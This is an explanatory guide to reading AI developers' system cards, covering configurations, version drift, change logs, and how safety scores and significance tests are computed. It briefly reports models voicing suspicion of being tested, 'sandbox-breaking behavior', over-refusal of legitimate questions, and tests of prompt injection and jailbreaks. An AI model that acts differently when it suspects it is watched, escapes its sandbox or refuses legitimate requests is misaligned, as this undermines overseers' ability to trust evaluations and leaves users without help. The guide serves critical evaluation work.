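# System cards as evidence of how language models handle health, financial and political questions

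## What a system card is and what kind of claim it makes

A system card is a document in which the developer of an AI model reports how it tested the model and what safeguards it put in place. Developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually publish one when they release a new model. A typical card also describes the dangers the developer looked for, the model's scores and the developer's reasons for releasing it.

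The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Most findings in a card are therefore self-reports by the company that sells the model. They may still be correct, but an outside assessor has to check them, meaning anyone who judges a model's safety without working for its developer, such as a regulator, a hospital buyer or a journalist. Checking is hardest for everyday questions about health, money and politics, where a bad answer can hurt someone without appearing to break any rule.

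### From the model card to the system card

System cards grew out of the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one or two pages should accompany every released model. The record had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. The main aim was to report results separately for different groups. One worked example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and a single average would have hidden that. The paper lists health care first among the areas where models seriously affect people's lives.

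Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writers' honesty. They thought it unlikely that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading presentation, whether deliberate or accidental, so they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

In February 2022, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* extended the card from a single model to a whole product, with a pilot card for the system that orders posts in an Instagram feed. Meta reasoned that models rarely work alone. The same image classifier may help flag harmful posts in one system and help choose posts to recommend in another, so a reader who knows only the classifier knows little about either system. Meta also admitted two difficulties that remain: systems keep changing after their cards come out, and too much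 detail can help an attacker.

OpenAI brought the name to general-purpose language models in March 2023 with its *GPT-4 System Card*. In a footnote, the card credits both earlier formats and counts usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model, and the card covered a dozen risk areas, from invented facts to weapons. OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive" and said it had cherry-picked its examples to illustrate particular dangers. The GPT-4 technical report also includes the card, after the appendix (OpenAI, 2023).

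The cards of 2026 are longer and their subjects have shifted. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), the chapter on catastrophic risks begins only on page 71. The health section starts on page 17 and ends by page 19. Monitorability, which concerns whether people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour, takes up more than 25 pages. No heading in the first nine chapters mentions finance or politics. Results on those subjects may still appear under a broader category, but a reader has to search for them.

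### Who publishes cards, and in what form

OpenAI now publishes its system cards as linked web pages with a PDF copy. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) points out that web publication makes a card easier to navigate but harder to cite stably, because the developer can update the page. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, opens with a change log. Some of OpenAI's cards are updates that rely on older ones. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in two earlier cards, so a reader must open those too.

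Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one long card per release and sometimes covers two products in it. Google divides the material between two documents. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counted 14 pages in the model card for Google's newest large model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 217 in a separate safety and security report. Someone who downloads only the card gets about a sixteenth of the pages. xAI has also used the name "model card" for documents on its Grok models.

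Meta kept to its original idea of explaining products to the people who use them. It released 22 cards on the ranking systems of Facebook and Instagram, and its *System cards* page also lists one for AI systems that generate text. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is called a Transparency Note, according to Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) in *Blueprints of Trust*. They warn that the lack of a common structure will confuse buyers who try to compare products. It also makes a document's title a poor guide to its contents.

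### The layers around a model

A chatbot user deals with several layers of software and rules, and a system card may cover all or only some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* distinguishes model-level mitigations, such as safety training, from product-level ones, such as limits on network access. The more general terms are model-level safeguard, for safe behaviour trained into the model, and system-level safeguard, for protection added around it.

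Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes in some detail how the company's safeguards fit together. The usage policy comes first because it defines what counts as misuse, and it includes guidance for healthcare and finance. Training then shapes the model's behaviour. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm, and passes what it learns to the staff who train the model. The company tests the model's behaviour before release, and most of the scores in a system card come from this stage.

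Other layers operate while people use the product. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and a developer can rewrite it without retraining anything. Classifiers are separate models that check conversations for particular violations. For example, when one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. The company can also warn users or terminate their accounts, and after launch its staff look for patterns of harm across many conversations.

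Product controls can also make up for a model's weaknesses. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then put a banner on Claude.ai that pointed users to an authoritative source. People who use the same model through another company's app don't get that banner, so a statement that "Claude" directs voters to reliable information would be true on one surface (the route by which a person uses a model) but could be false on another.

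A system can differ greatly from its underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model, with stricter biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. The user then reads the output of a model that is not the subject of the Fable card.

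### The parts of a safety claim

A sentence such as "the new model is safer on medical questions" condenses at least six pieces of information. An old result from the GPT-4 card illustrates them well because OpenAI described its method in some detail. The company reported that GPT-4 avoided "open-domain hallucinations" better than its predecessor did. These are false statements about the world, made confidently and without reference to any supplied text.

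| Part of the claim | The GPT-4 result of 2023 | What an assessor would ask next |
|---|---|---|
| System | The launch version of GPT-4, against OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model | Did a system prompt or a search tool sit around either model? |
| Prompts | Real-world data that carried a flag as not factual | How many items, and on which subjects? |
| Standard | A "factual" set that OpenAI built by reviewing the flagged data | Who settled the doubtful facts? |
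| Grader | Comparison with that set, plus human evaluators | How often did two graders disagree? |
| Result | 19 percentage points better | From what rate to what rate? |
| Inference | Users will meet fewer false statements | Do ordinary questions resemble the flagged ones? |

The prompts are the part of this comparison most open to doubt. The fixed collection of prompts used to produce a score is called an evaluation set, and the choice of set can favor one model over another. If the flagged data came from an older model's answers, the set over-represents that model's failures, and almost any successor would look better on it. The improvement could be real but smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI has kept the general approach in the GPT-6 Astra card, which reports on hallucinations under the heading of cases flagged by users.

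The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response passes. OpenAI reported a 29-point improvement on "closed-domain" hallucinations, where a model adds something that isn't in a text it was told to rely on. It used GPT-4 itself as a grader, alongside human evaluation. A model that grades responses from the same kind of model may miss the errors they share. The practice is now routine, and Anthropic also has its models grade Claude's responses in safety tests, with human review as a check.

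Summaries in recent cards often keep only two of the six parts. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the executive summary describes results on mental health as "comparable to Claude Opus 5's". This identifies the system and gives a relative result, but a reader who stops there does not know what the test conversations looked like or what counted as a pass. A comparable result is also good only if the earlier model did well.

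Test scores alone cannot show how a model behaves in real use. Even a perfectly run test can reveal little about how a model responds to the public if people phrase things differently or return to a subject over weeks. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced a suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that the company acknowledges this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

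### Descriptions, results and assurances

System cards mix three kinds of statement, often within a paragraph. They describe the safeguards the developer built, report measured test results, and give assurances about deployment. These assurances are the developer's judgement that the product is safe enough to release or that a protection will hold.

The November release of Fable 5.2 includes all three kinds of claim. Anthropic describes how the system works when it says that a blocked request goes to another model. It also reports a measurement, about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Finally, according to Help Net Security, it gives an assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks does not support that assurance, because the classifiers could have stopped catching harmless requests, as Anthropic wants, or begun to miss harmful ones. Telling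 these apart requires knowing the share of harmful requests that get through.

An assurance can also change even if a model's scores do not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This is a reasonable way to form a judgement, and outsiders can dispute it, but nobody can rerun it like a test.

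Some statements in system cards are worded as one kind of claim but make another. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon reports that results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that thezvi quotes with some unease. This sounds like a measurement, but without the threshold and the score it is an assurance. Samadi argues more generally that fluent prose can make a narrow benchmark or an internal threshold read like a conclusion about safety, and that the better cards let a reader trace how a test supports a claim. Readers can therefore mark each sentence as description, result or assurance before deciding how much weight to give it.

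### Why health, finance and politics are hard to report on

Much safety testing grew up around requests that a model should refuse. For GPT-4, OpenAI built sets of prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, and measured how likely the model was to produce such content. A refusal always passes this kind of test. That is appropriate when someone asks for help with an attack, but not when a parent asks for the right dose of a fever medicine and needs a correct answer. A model that declined every medical question would get a perfect score for avoiding harmful output, yet it would be useless and perhaps dangerous. Over-refusal, which means declining a request that is sensitive in subject but proper to answer, therefore needs its own measure.

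When the right response to a question is a good answer, someone has to define what makes an answer good. On thezvi's reading, Google's policy bars medical information that contradicts scientific or medical consensus and permits advice in line with it. That rule is workable for vaccines but helps less where guidelines differ between countries or doctors disagree. A good answer also depends on who is asking, since a detailed answer about drug interactions may suit a pharmacist but mislead a frightened patient.

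This problem is worse for financial questions. Whether someone should pay off a loan or put the money into a pension depends on their age, debts, income and tax law, and a two-line test prompt includes almost none of that. A grader can check the arithmetic, but it is harder to judge whether the advice suited the person. What a professional may lawfully recommend also varies by country.

Political questions often have no answer key, so developers tend to score how two answers compare. In 2025, Anthropic described giving Claude prompts with opposing viewpoints and comparing the responses for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalency and consistency. Of these, only factuality can be checked against something other than the paired response. Two answers can also match in length and tone while both rely on assumptions that one side rejects, and the people who write the prompts bring their own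 views. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its expert testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced how they tested the model on politics and values.

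## Establishing which model and which safeguards were tested

A score in a system card comes from testing one configuration of a model, which includes its version, the means of access, the instructions and the safeguards. People often use a different configuration, and the score may not apply to it. An assessor should therefore begin by listing the configuration the buyer or the public will use alongside the one the developer tested, and marking the differences.

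### Six settings to match

Most of the differences come from six settings: model version, surface, system prompt, reasoning setting, language, and whether system-level safeguards were on. Suppose a pharmacy chain plans to build a chatbot for customers who write in English or Spanish. It will use Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model, through the API, which lets another company's software call the model. The table compares that plan with the main harmful-request tests in the system card Anthropic published on June 30, 2026.

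| Setting | What Anthropic tested | What the pharmacy would run |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The final snapshot of Sonnet 5 before release | Whichever version its software requests |
| Surface | API and claude.ai, with separate results | API |
| System prompt | None, or a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt | The pharmacy's own |
| Reasoning | An average of "thinking" on and off | On, unless the pharmacy turns it off |
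| Language | Seven languages pooled, without Spanish | English and Spanish |
| System-level safeguards | Off | Anthropic's filters on API traffic, plus any the pharmacy adds |

It is easy to overlook whether a model was tested with reasoning on. Many models can work through a problem before they answer, which Anthropic calls thinking, and Sonnet 5 does this by default on both the API and claude.ai. Its average in the card also includes responses with thinking turned off, a setting most people will never select. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only run with thinking on, so Anthropic reports thinking-only results for them in the same tables.

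OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card for that family of models, reports safety measured at the lowest reasoning setting in use and capability measured at the highest. OpenAI chose the lowest setting for safety because it covers the vast majority of usage. But the same update gave paying subscribers a slider to increase reasoning effort, and the safety scores don't cover those higher settings.

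Language needs a separate check because a pooled average can hide poor results in one language. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so the pharmacy would have to run its own tests in Spanish.

Anthropic seems to use "safeguards" in two senses in the Sonnet 5 card. In the introduction, it states that its evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. This seems to mean model-level safeguards, because the introduction contrasts the finished model with a "helpful-only" version. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic specifies that the results show the model without the safeguards it deploys in production, which are system-level ones. Someone who reads only the introduction could easily conclude that the filters were running in those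 tests.

Safeguards can greatly change a model's score. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 52.7% of tasks with all safeguards off, but Anthropic reports a score of 0 with the default safeguards on. The main harmful-request tables don't include results both with and without safeguards, so they don't show how much the production filters would change the scores.

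### What the Sonnet 5 figures tell a business and an app user

The Sonnet 5 card is still good to practise on because Anthropic reports most safety results twice, once for the API without a system prompt and once with the claude.ai prompt. It kept this split in its July card for Claude Opus 5.

The first measure in the table below is the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas, that the model answered without helping the person do harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests in the same areas that it refused. In both tests, each request is a single prompt that receives a single response. The child-safety tests use longer conversations in which another Claude model plays the user, and a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

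| Measure | Sonnet 5, API | Sonnet 5, claude.ai | Sonnet 4.6, API | Sonnet 4.6, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | 96.65% | 99.20% | 97.71% | 98.29% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.59% | 1.54% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Appropriate child-safety conversations | 88% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

For someone using the app, the system prompt cuts Sonnet 5's harmful answers from about 34 to 8 per thousand harmful requests, but raises refusals from about 6 to 15 per thousand legitimate ones. Whether this is a good trade-off depends partly on the mix of requests. If an app receives three legitimate sensitive questions for every harmful one, the prompt adds slightly more refusals than it prevents harmful answers. That may still be worthwhile, since a harmful answer can do much more damage than an unnecessary refusal. A card that printed only the first row would leave out the increase in refusals.

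The 99.20% in the claude.ai column is also a result for only part of the app, the model with a near-final system prompt but without the production filters. Those filters probably stop some of the remaining harmful answers, and they may also block some legitimate questions.

For a business on the API, the first column is a starting point, because a real product will have its own system prompt. In that column, the score fell from 97.71% for Sonnet 4.6 to 96.65% for Sonnet 5, so the rate of failing responses rose by nearly half, from 2.29% to 3.35%. Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to conversations about illegal substances, where advice on reducing harm sometimes extended to specific doses. This would matter to the pharmacy, whose own subject is close to that one. On claude.ai, the same upgrade cuts failures by more than half. On these results, Sonnet 5 is safer than Sonnet 4.6 for app users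 but not for a business that supplies no system prompt.

A system prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another, or may make its results worse. In the child-safety results, Sonnet 5 improves from 88% to 96% with the claude.ai system prompt, while Sonnet 4.6 falls from 92% to 85%. Anthropic gives margins of error of two to four points, so neither change is likely to be due to chance alone. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall, but it observes that the current prompt is sometimes more permissive toward fictional and creative framings, which may be part of the reason.

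On single-turn harmful requests about child safety, Sonnet 5 scores 99.95% on the API and 99.89% on claude.ai, which is no real difference. Its weaknesses emerged only over several turns. Anthropic found that most were less-than-ideal answers, such as overly specific advice about selfies, but occasionally a harmless-sounding framing drew out information related to grooming. These lapses occurred mostly on the API.

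That matters because claude.ai is only for adults, while a business may build a product for minors if it adds the further safeguards that Anthropic's usage policy requires. A school-tutoring company that quoted the 96% in a sales document would be citing a result from a system it doesn't run.

A business can try to close the gap. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own apps, so outsiders can read the released version of the instructions behind the claude.ai column. Anthropic also encourages API developers to adopt comparable language wherever users may be in distress, a subject on which Sonnet 5's results differ even more between the two surfaces. Copying the language is a reasonable start, but the business then has to test the result, because its other instructions may interfere. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system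 prompts, so a deployment could score below 96.65%.

### OpenAI's tests of the model alone

OpenAI runs most of its content tests without system-level safeguards. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the model that became ChatGPT's everyday default in May, explains that the company wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its safety bar. Testing the bare model is useful because an outer filter can fail, and a company that uses the model through the API may not get every protection that ChatGPT has. It also shows whether the developer relies on filters to compensate for weaker training.

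It is much less informative for a ChatGPT user. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.806 on difficult prompts about sexual content, down from 0.857 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI reports the drop as statistically significant. The company describes an additional system-level safeguard that should keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, but it publishes no score with that safeguard on.

The same card shows that OpenAI can measure the model and its safeguards together. On a hard set of synthetic prompts about biological threats, the model alone avoided a violating response 48.1% of the time. When OpenAI added its automated monitors, the rate rose to 92.3%. The monitors caught about 85% of the model's violating responses, leaving violations in about one case in 13. A reader who saw only one of these rates would badly misjudge the other configuration.

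OpenAI ran the combined test because the model's own scores had fallen. The sexual-content score had fallen too, so the same reasoning would have justified a combined test there. OpenAI may have put biological weapons first because they are a graver danger, but parents and schools still have no combined result for sexual content. The 85% can't be applied to other subjects, because the monitors in that test look for biological threats.

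For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still tested the bare model by default, but it ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. It also tested some ambiguous conversations with safety context, a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. An assessor therefore has to check the configuration for each table.

### Version drift

Even if the tested model is exactly the one released, its results can be out of date a month later, because developers change models without changing their names. OpenAI's August update, for example, has separate columns for the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant, a May update and a June update. On the benchmark for gore, the launch version scores 0.604, the May version 0.797 and the June version 0.827. For sexual content, the scores are 0.836, 0.989 and 0.970. Someone who warned in July about GPT-5.5 Instant's sexual-content result,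 based on the original card, would have been describing a version that ChatGPT had already replaced.

One name can also refer to two models at once. In August, people who selected GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got a new version, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, kept the July version. In the update, OpenAI distinguishes them by month of release. If a supplier tells a hospital buyer that its product uses "GPT-5.6 Sol", the buyer also needs the release month to identify the version.

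API customers have a similar problem because OpenAI offers them an alias, "chat-latest", that points to the current chat model instead of a fixed version. A business that uses it can receive a different model without changing its own code, and its old test results then no longer describe the model its customers use. The GPT-5.5 Instant card doesn't mention the alias, so the business has to match dates and versions itself. Where OpenAI offers a fixed version, the business can avoid the problem by naming that version. Otherwise it should date its tests and repeat them after each update.

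Drift also affects the scores a new card gives for older models, which may not describe those models as they were at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, uses the latest versions of older models for its comparison values. OpenAI adds that policies, graders and datasets also change, and that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in other cards.

OpenAI's May and August scores for hateful content are probably not directly comparable. The May card gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.827. The August table gave GPT-5.6 Sol 0.982 and GPT-5.5 Instant, apparently in its launch version, 1.000. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the May score suggests a large improvement, but within the August table it scores slightly lower than the older model. Since the older model seems to be the same one in both months, its rise from 0.827 to 1.000 probably reflects changes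 in the test or its grading, along with some random variation.

Anthropic's figures for the same model also change between cards. *Section 8*, an outsider's summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, records an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic lists Mythos Preview at 95.86% and attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. The difference of two percentage points is about twice the gap between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 on the API, so a trend based on each model's launch card could easily be in the wrong direction. It is safer to compare models only within one table.

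### One card for several products

A single system card may cover several systems, and not every test or safeguard applies to all of them. The GPT-5.6 card describes three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI lists new classifiers that can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is producing it, but names only Sol and Terra as having them. It also replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often unsafe answers would occur, but only with Sol. Readers therefore can't assume that the classifiers or the forecast apply to Luna.

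Sometimes the user doesn't choose the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers two models, and a third option, GPT-5.1 Auto, sends each question to whichever model suits the question. An assessor who wants to know how ChatGPT answers medical questions under Auto would need both models' scores and the share of those questions sent to each.

Developers can also add products to a card after publishing it. Within four weeks of releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had added appendices on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended is a different system from a chatbot, even when both use the same model, so Astra's scores on chat responses aren't enough to establish how a dot will behave.

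### Using change logs

A change log lists the edits a developer has made to a card since publication. It is the quickest way to find out whether a quoted figure has changed, but the entries vary greatly in importance. An assessor can sort them by effect into corrected numbers, corrected descriptions of methods, new material, and fixed typing errors.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has examples of each. Most entries are minor, such as fixes for a repeated "of" and a wrong figure label. The company also added a section on a web-browsing test and a paragraph clarifying that it still did not train on the model's written reasoning. Two entries dated November 24 matter much more, and they have to be read together to be fully understood.

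Both entries concern ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The first replaces a chart of scores on the public test set with scores that the test's organisers had reported on a semi-private set. The second corrects a statement about training. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles. The withdrawn chart therefore appears to have shown scores on puzzles that the model could have seen during training. The new chart alone does not explain why the old one was misleading. It avoids the problem because Anthropic did not train on the semi-private set.

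The corrections don't change the card's safety chapters, so a citation of its political-bias results would be unaffected. Checking which sections were corrected takes a minute and prevents the common overreaction of distrusting a whole card because one figure changed.

Some changes to a card are easier to find outside its change log. The Sonnet 5 card came out without a log. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside tracker of such documents, noticed that Anthropic later added one, with a July 10 entry about BrowseComp, a web-search test. ConductAtlas compared the versions and found formatting corrections but no apparent change to the safety findings. OpenAI inserted a passage on automated attack testing, dated August 3, into the body of the GPT-5.6 card. Searching a card for the word "added" helps find such passages.

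Even a detailed log may leave out what an assessor needs. According to the log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench values after a misconfiguration, but the entry doesn't give the old numbers. According to another entry, the company removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. Anyone who had cited the chart would need a saved copy to show what it contained. An assessor should download the card on first reading, record the date, and compare the copy with the live version before publishing anything that depends on it.

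A developer may also publish changes in a separate document. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its cards, includes an addendum to the Astra card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra and an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card dated October 29, 2026. An assessor who reopened only the original Luna card could miss the October addendum.

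## Reading a safety score

In May 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.827 for hateful content. This means that 82.7% of the model's responses to one set of prompts passed under OpenAI's own content policy. The other 17.3% is not the share of all conversations in which the chatbot produces something hateful. How worrying these failures are depends on how OpenAI chose the prompts, how many it used and how often the grader was right.

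### Hard prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI built this evaluation set around real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. It warns in its cards that the error rates do not represent average traffic, but does not say how much they differ from the rates in average traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare several models' results on hard prompts with the rate of violations in real ChatGPT conversations after release. These are some of their figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026.

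| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Violations per 100,000 responses in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence (later renamed "gore") | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The failure rate on hard prompts is nearly 150 times the rate in real use for hate, about 60 times for sexual content, and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. The order of the categories also changes. The model failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content in the hard test, but in real use, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence.

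A low rate can still add up to many incidents. At 39 hate-policy violations per 100,000 responses, a billion responses would include 390,000 violations.

The hard prompts were also a weak guide to whether a new model would do better or worse than the last one. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases, and results on the hard prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show any change. In one of the other three, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard prompts between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

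Even when a safety score correctly predicts the direction of a change in real use, it may not predict the size. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement on non-violent illicit activity. Failures in that category fell from 7.7% to zero on the hard prompts, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 in real use.

Williams and colleagues instead propose deployment simulation. They take past conversations, delete the old model's last response, have the new model write a replacement and count the violations. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, but it was less accurate on exact rates. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the old one, and its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The study is a self-report, but the researchers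 fixed their final forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, and they published a correction that made their method look worse.

Their real-use rates also leave out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A company that builds on the API therefore cannot assume its customers will see the same rates.

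Hard prompts are still needed to test for failures that are rare but severe. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that the simulation can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A set of hard prompts can include a hundred examples of such a case. The score on that set is evidence of how the model handles those cases, but it is little evidence of how often they arise.

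### Saturated tests and their replacements

A test is saturated when nearly every recent model passes nearly every item. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that its older standard test of disallowed content was saturated. The test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, so the company planned to stop publishing its results and rely on a harder set of items.

The July card for GPT-5.6 includes a saturated test of whether hidden instructions in material from connected apps could hijack the model. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.998, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, and the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.999 and 1.000. These scores are too close to help a buyer choose between the models. On a harder version that used search results and function calls, the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.910, 0.946 and 0.897, and the cheaper Terra scored higher than the flagship Sol. By September,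 OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models had saturated them.

When a developer retires a test, readers can no longer use it to compare new models with older ones. A saturated test also still has some value for detecting regressions, since a sudden fall from 0.999 to 0.95 would be alarming in any model. Ideally, a developer would keep running the old test and report the result only when it changed.

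A replacement test built from older models' failures tends to exaggerate newer models' improvement, as the flagged data may have done in the GPT-4 test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. The developer runs it once, keeps the 200 or so prompts it failed, and tests an identical copy on them. The copy will pass about 160, so the pass rate appears to rise from 0% to 80% even though the model has not changed.

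Running the old model again on the new set removes this illusion, but the set is still biased towards prompts that the old model persistently fails. OpenAI acknowledges this in the GPT-6 Astra card. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) are expected, because the test's prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Some of Astra's lead on that test therefore comes from the choice of prompts.

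### Scores that cannot be compared

A model's score can change because the developer changed what a category includes, even if the category's name stays the same. Between the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate". On the hard prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.943 for hate and 0.790 for harassment. If the two sets had the same number of prompts, the same model would score about 0.867 in the merged category, almost 0.08 lower than its original score for hate.

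OpenAI also changed its graders after the original GPT-5 card, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results before comparing them with those of later models. OpenAI now corrects its health scores for answer length, so comparing older and newer health scores requires the same care.

A safety score depends just as much on what is counted. Most of OpenAI's content tests score a model's final response, but its simulated mental-health conversations count every message the model sends. Its multi-turn jailbreak test counts a success only if the model resists every attempt in a series. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99 to the 100th power), so 99% and 37% could both be accurate scores for the same model. The grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way, since a single false alarm in those 100 attempts changes a success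 into a failure.

Comparisons between companies are weaker still, because each developer writes its own prompts and applies its own policy. thezvi complains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests only on their own models, which leaves readers wondering whether a score is good. He wants each company to test the other's models. Until they do, a score of 0.96 from each company is not evidence that their models are equally safe.

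### How to read an asterisk

The main safety table in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card compares the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant and marks each statistically significant change with an asterisk. The four largest drops in score look odd together.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fall in points | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | 16.4 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | 7.7 | No |
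| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 5.7 | No |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | 5.1 | Yes |

The smallest fall has an asterisk, while two larger ones do not. The reason lies in how the test works.

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test. "Paired" means that both models answer the same prompts. Prompts that both models pass, or both fail, don't show which model is safer, so the test excludes them. It uses only the number of prompts that the old model passed and the new one failed (*b*) and the number that the old model failed and the new one passed (*c*).

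If the two models were equally safe, each changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test calculates how often *b* + *c* fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That probability is the p-value. "Exact" means that the calculation uses the coin-toss probabilities themselves instead of an approximation. When *b* is larger than *c*, the two-sided version, which counts uneven splits in either direction, is:

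p = 2 × (the probability of *c* or fewer heads in *b* + *c* fair tosses)

By convention, a result counts as significant if p is below 0.05.

The formula is simple for the extremism row. GPT-5.3 Instant passed every prompt, so every changed result is a new failure and *c* is zero. The chance that *b* tosses all land the same chosen way is (1/2)^*b*, and doubling it gives p = 2^(1−*b*). The row would therefore get an asterisk with six new failures (p = 0.031) but not with five (p = 0.0625).

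Since OpenAI did not mark the change, the new model had at most five failures. Its score of 0.943 means it failed about 5.7% of the prompts, so the set has no more than about 88 prompts.

GPT-5.2 Instant's extremism score in the same row, 0.981, allows a better guess at the number of prompts. Of the sizes up to 88, only 53 prompts can produce both scores after rounding, with one failure for GPT-5.2 Instant and three for GPT-5.5 Instant. Three new failures give a p-value of 0.25.

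These estimates assume one pass-or-fail result per prompt, the same prompts for each model and a 5% threshold, which OpenAI does not state beside the table. If OpenAI used 10%, as it did for some forecasts in the GPT-5.6 card, the limit would be four failures and 70 prompts, and 53 would still fit. If it averaged several responses to each prompt, the calculation would not hold.

The fall for sexual content has an asterisk despite being smaller because the prompt set was larger. A fall can reach significance only if the new model failed at least six more prompts than the old one, as it would with six new failures and no recoveries. The set must have had at least 116 prompts for a difference of six to equal only 5.1 points, and that is well above the largest possible size of the extremism set.

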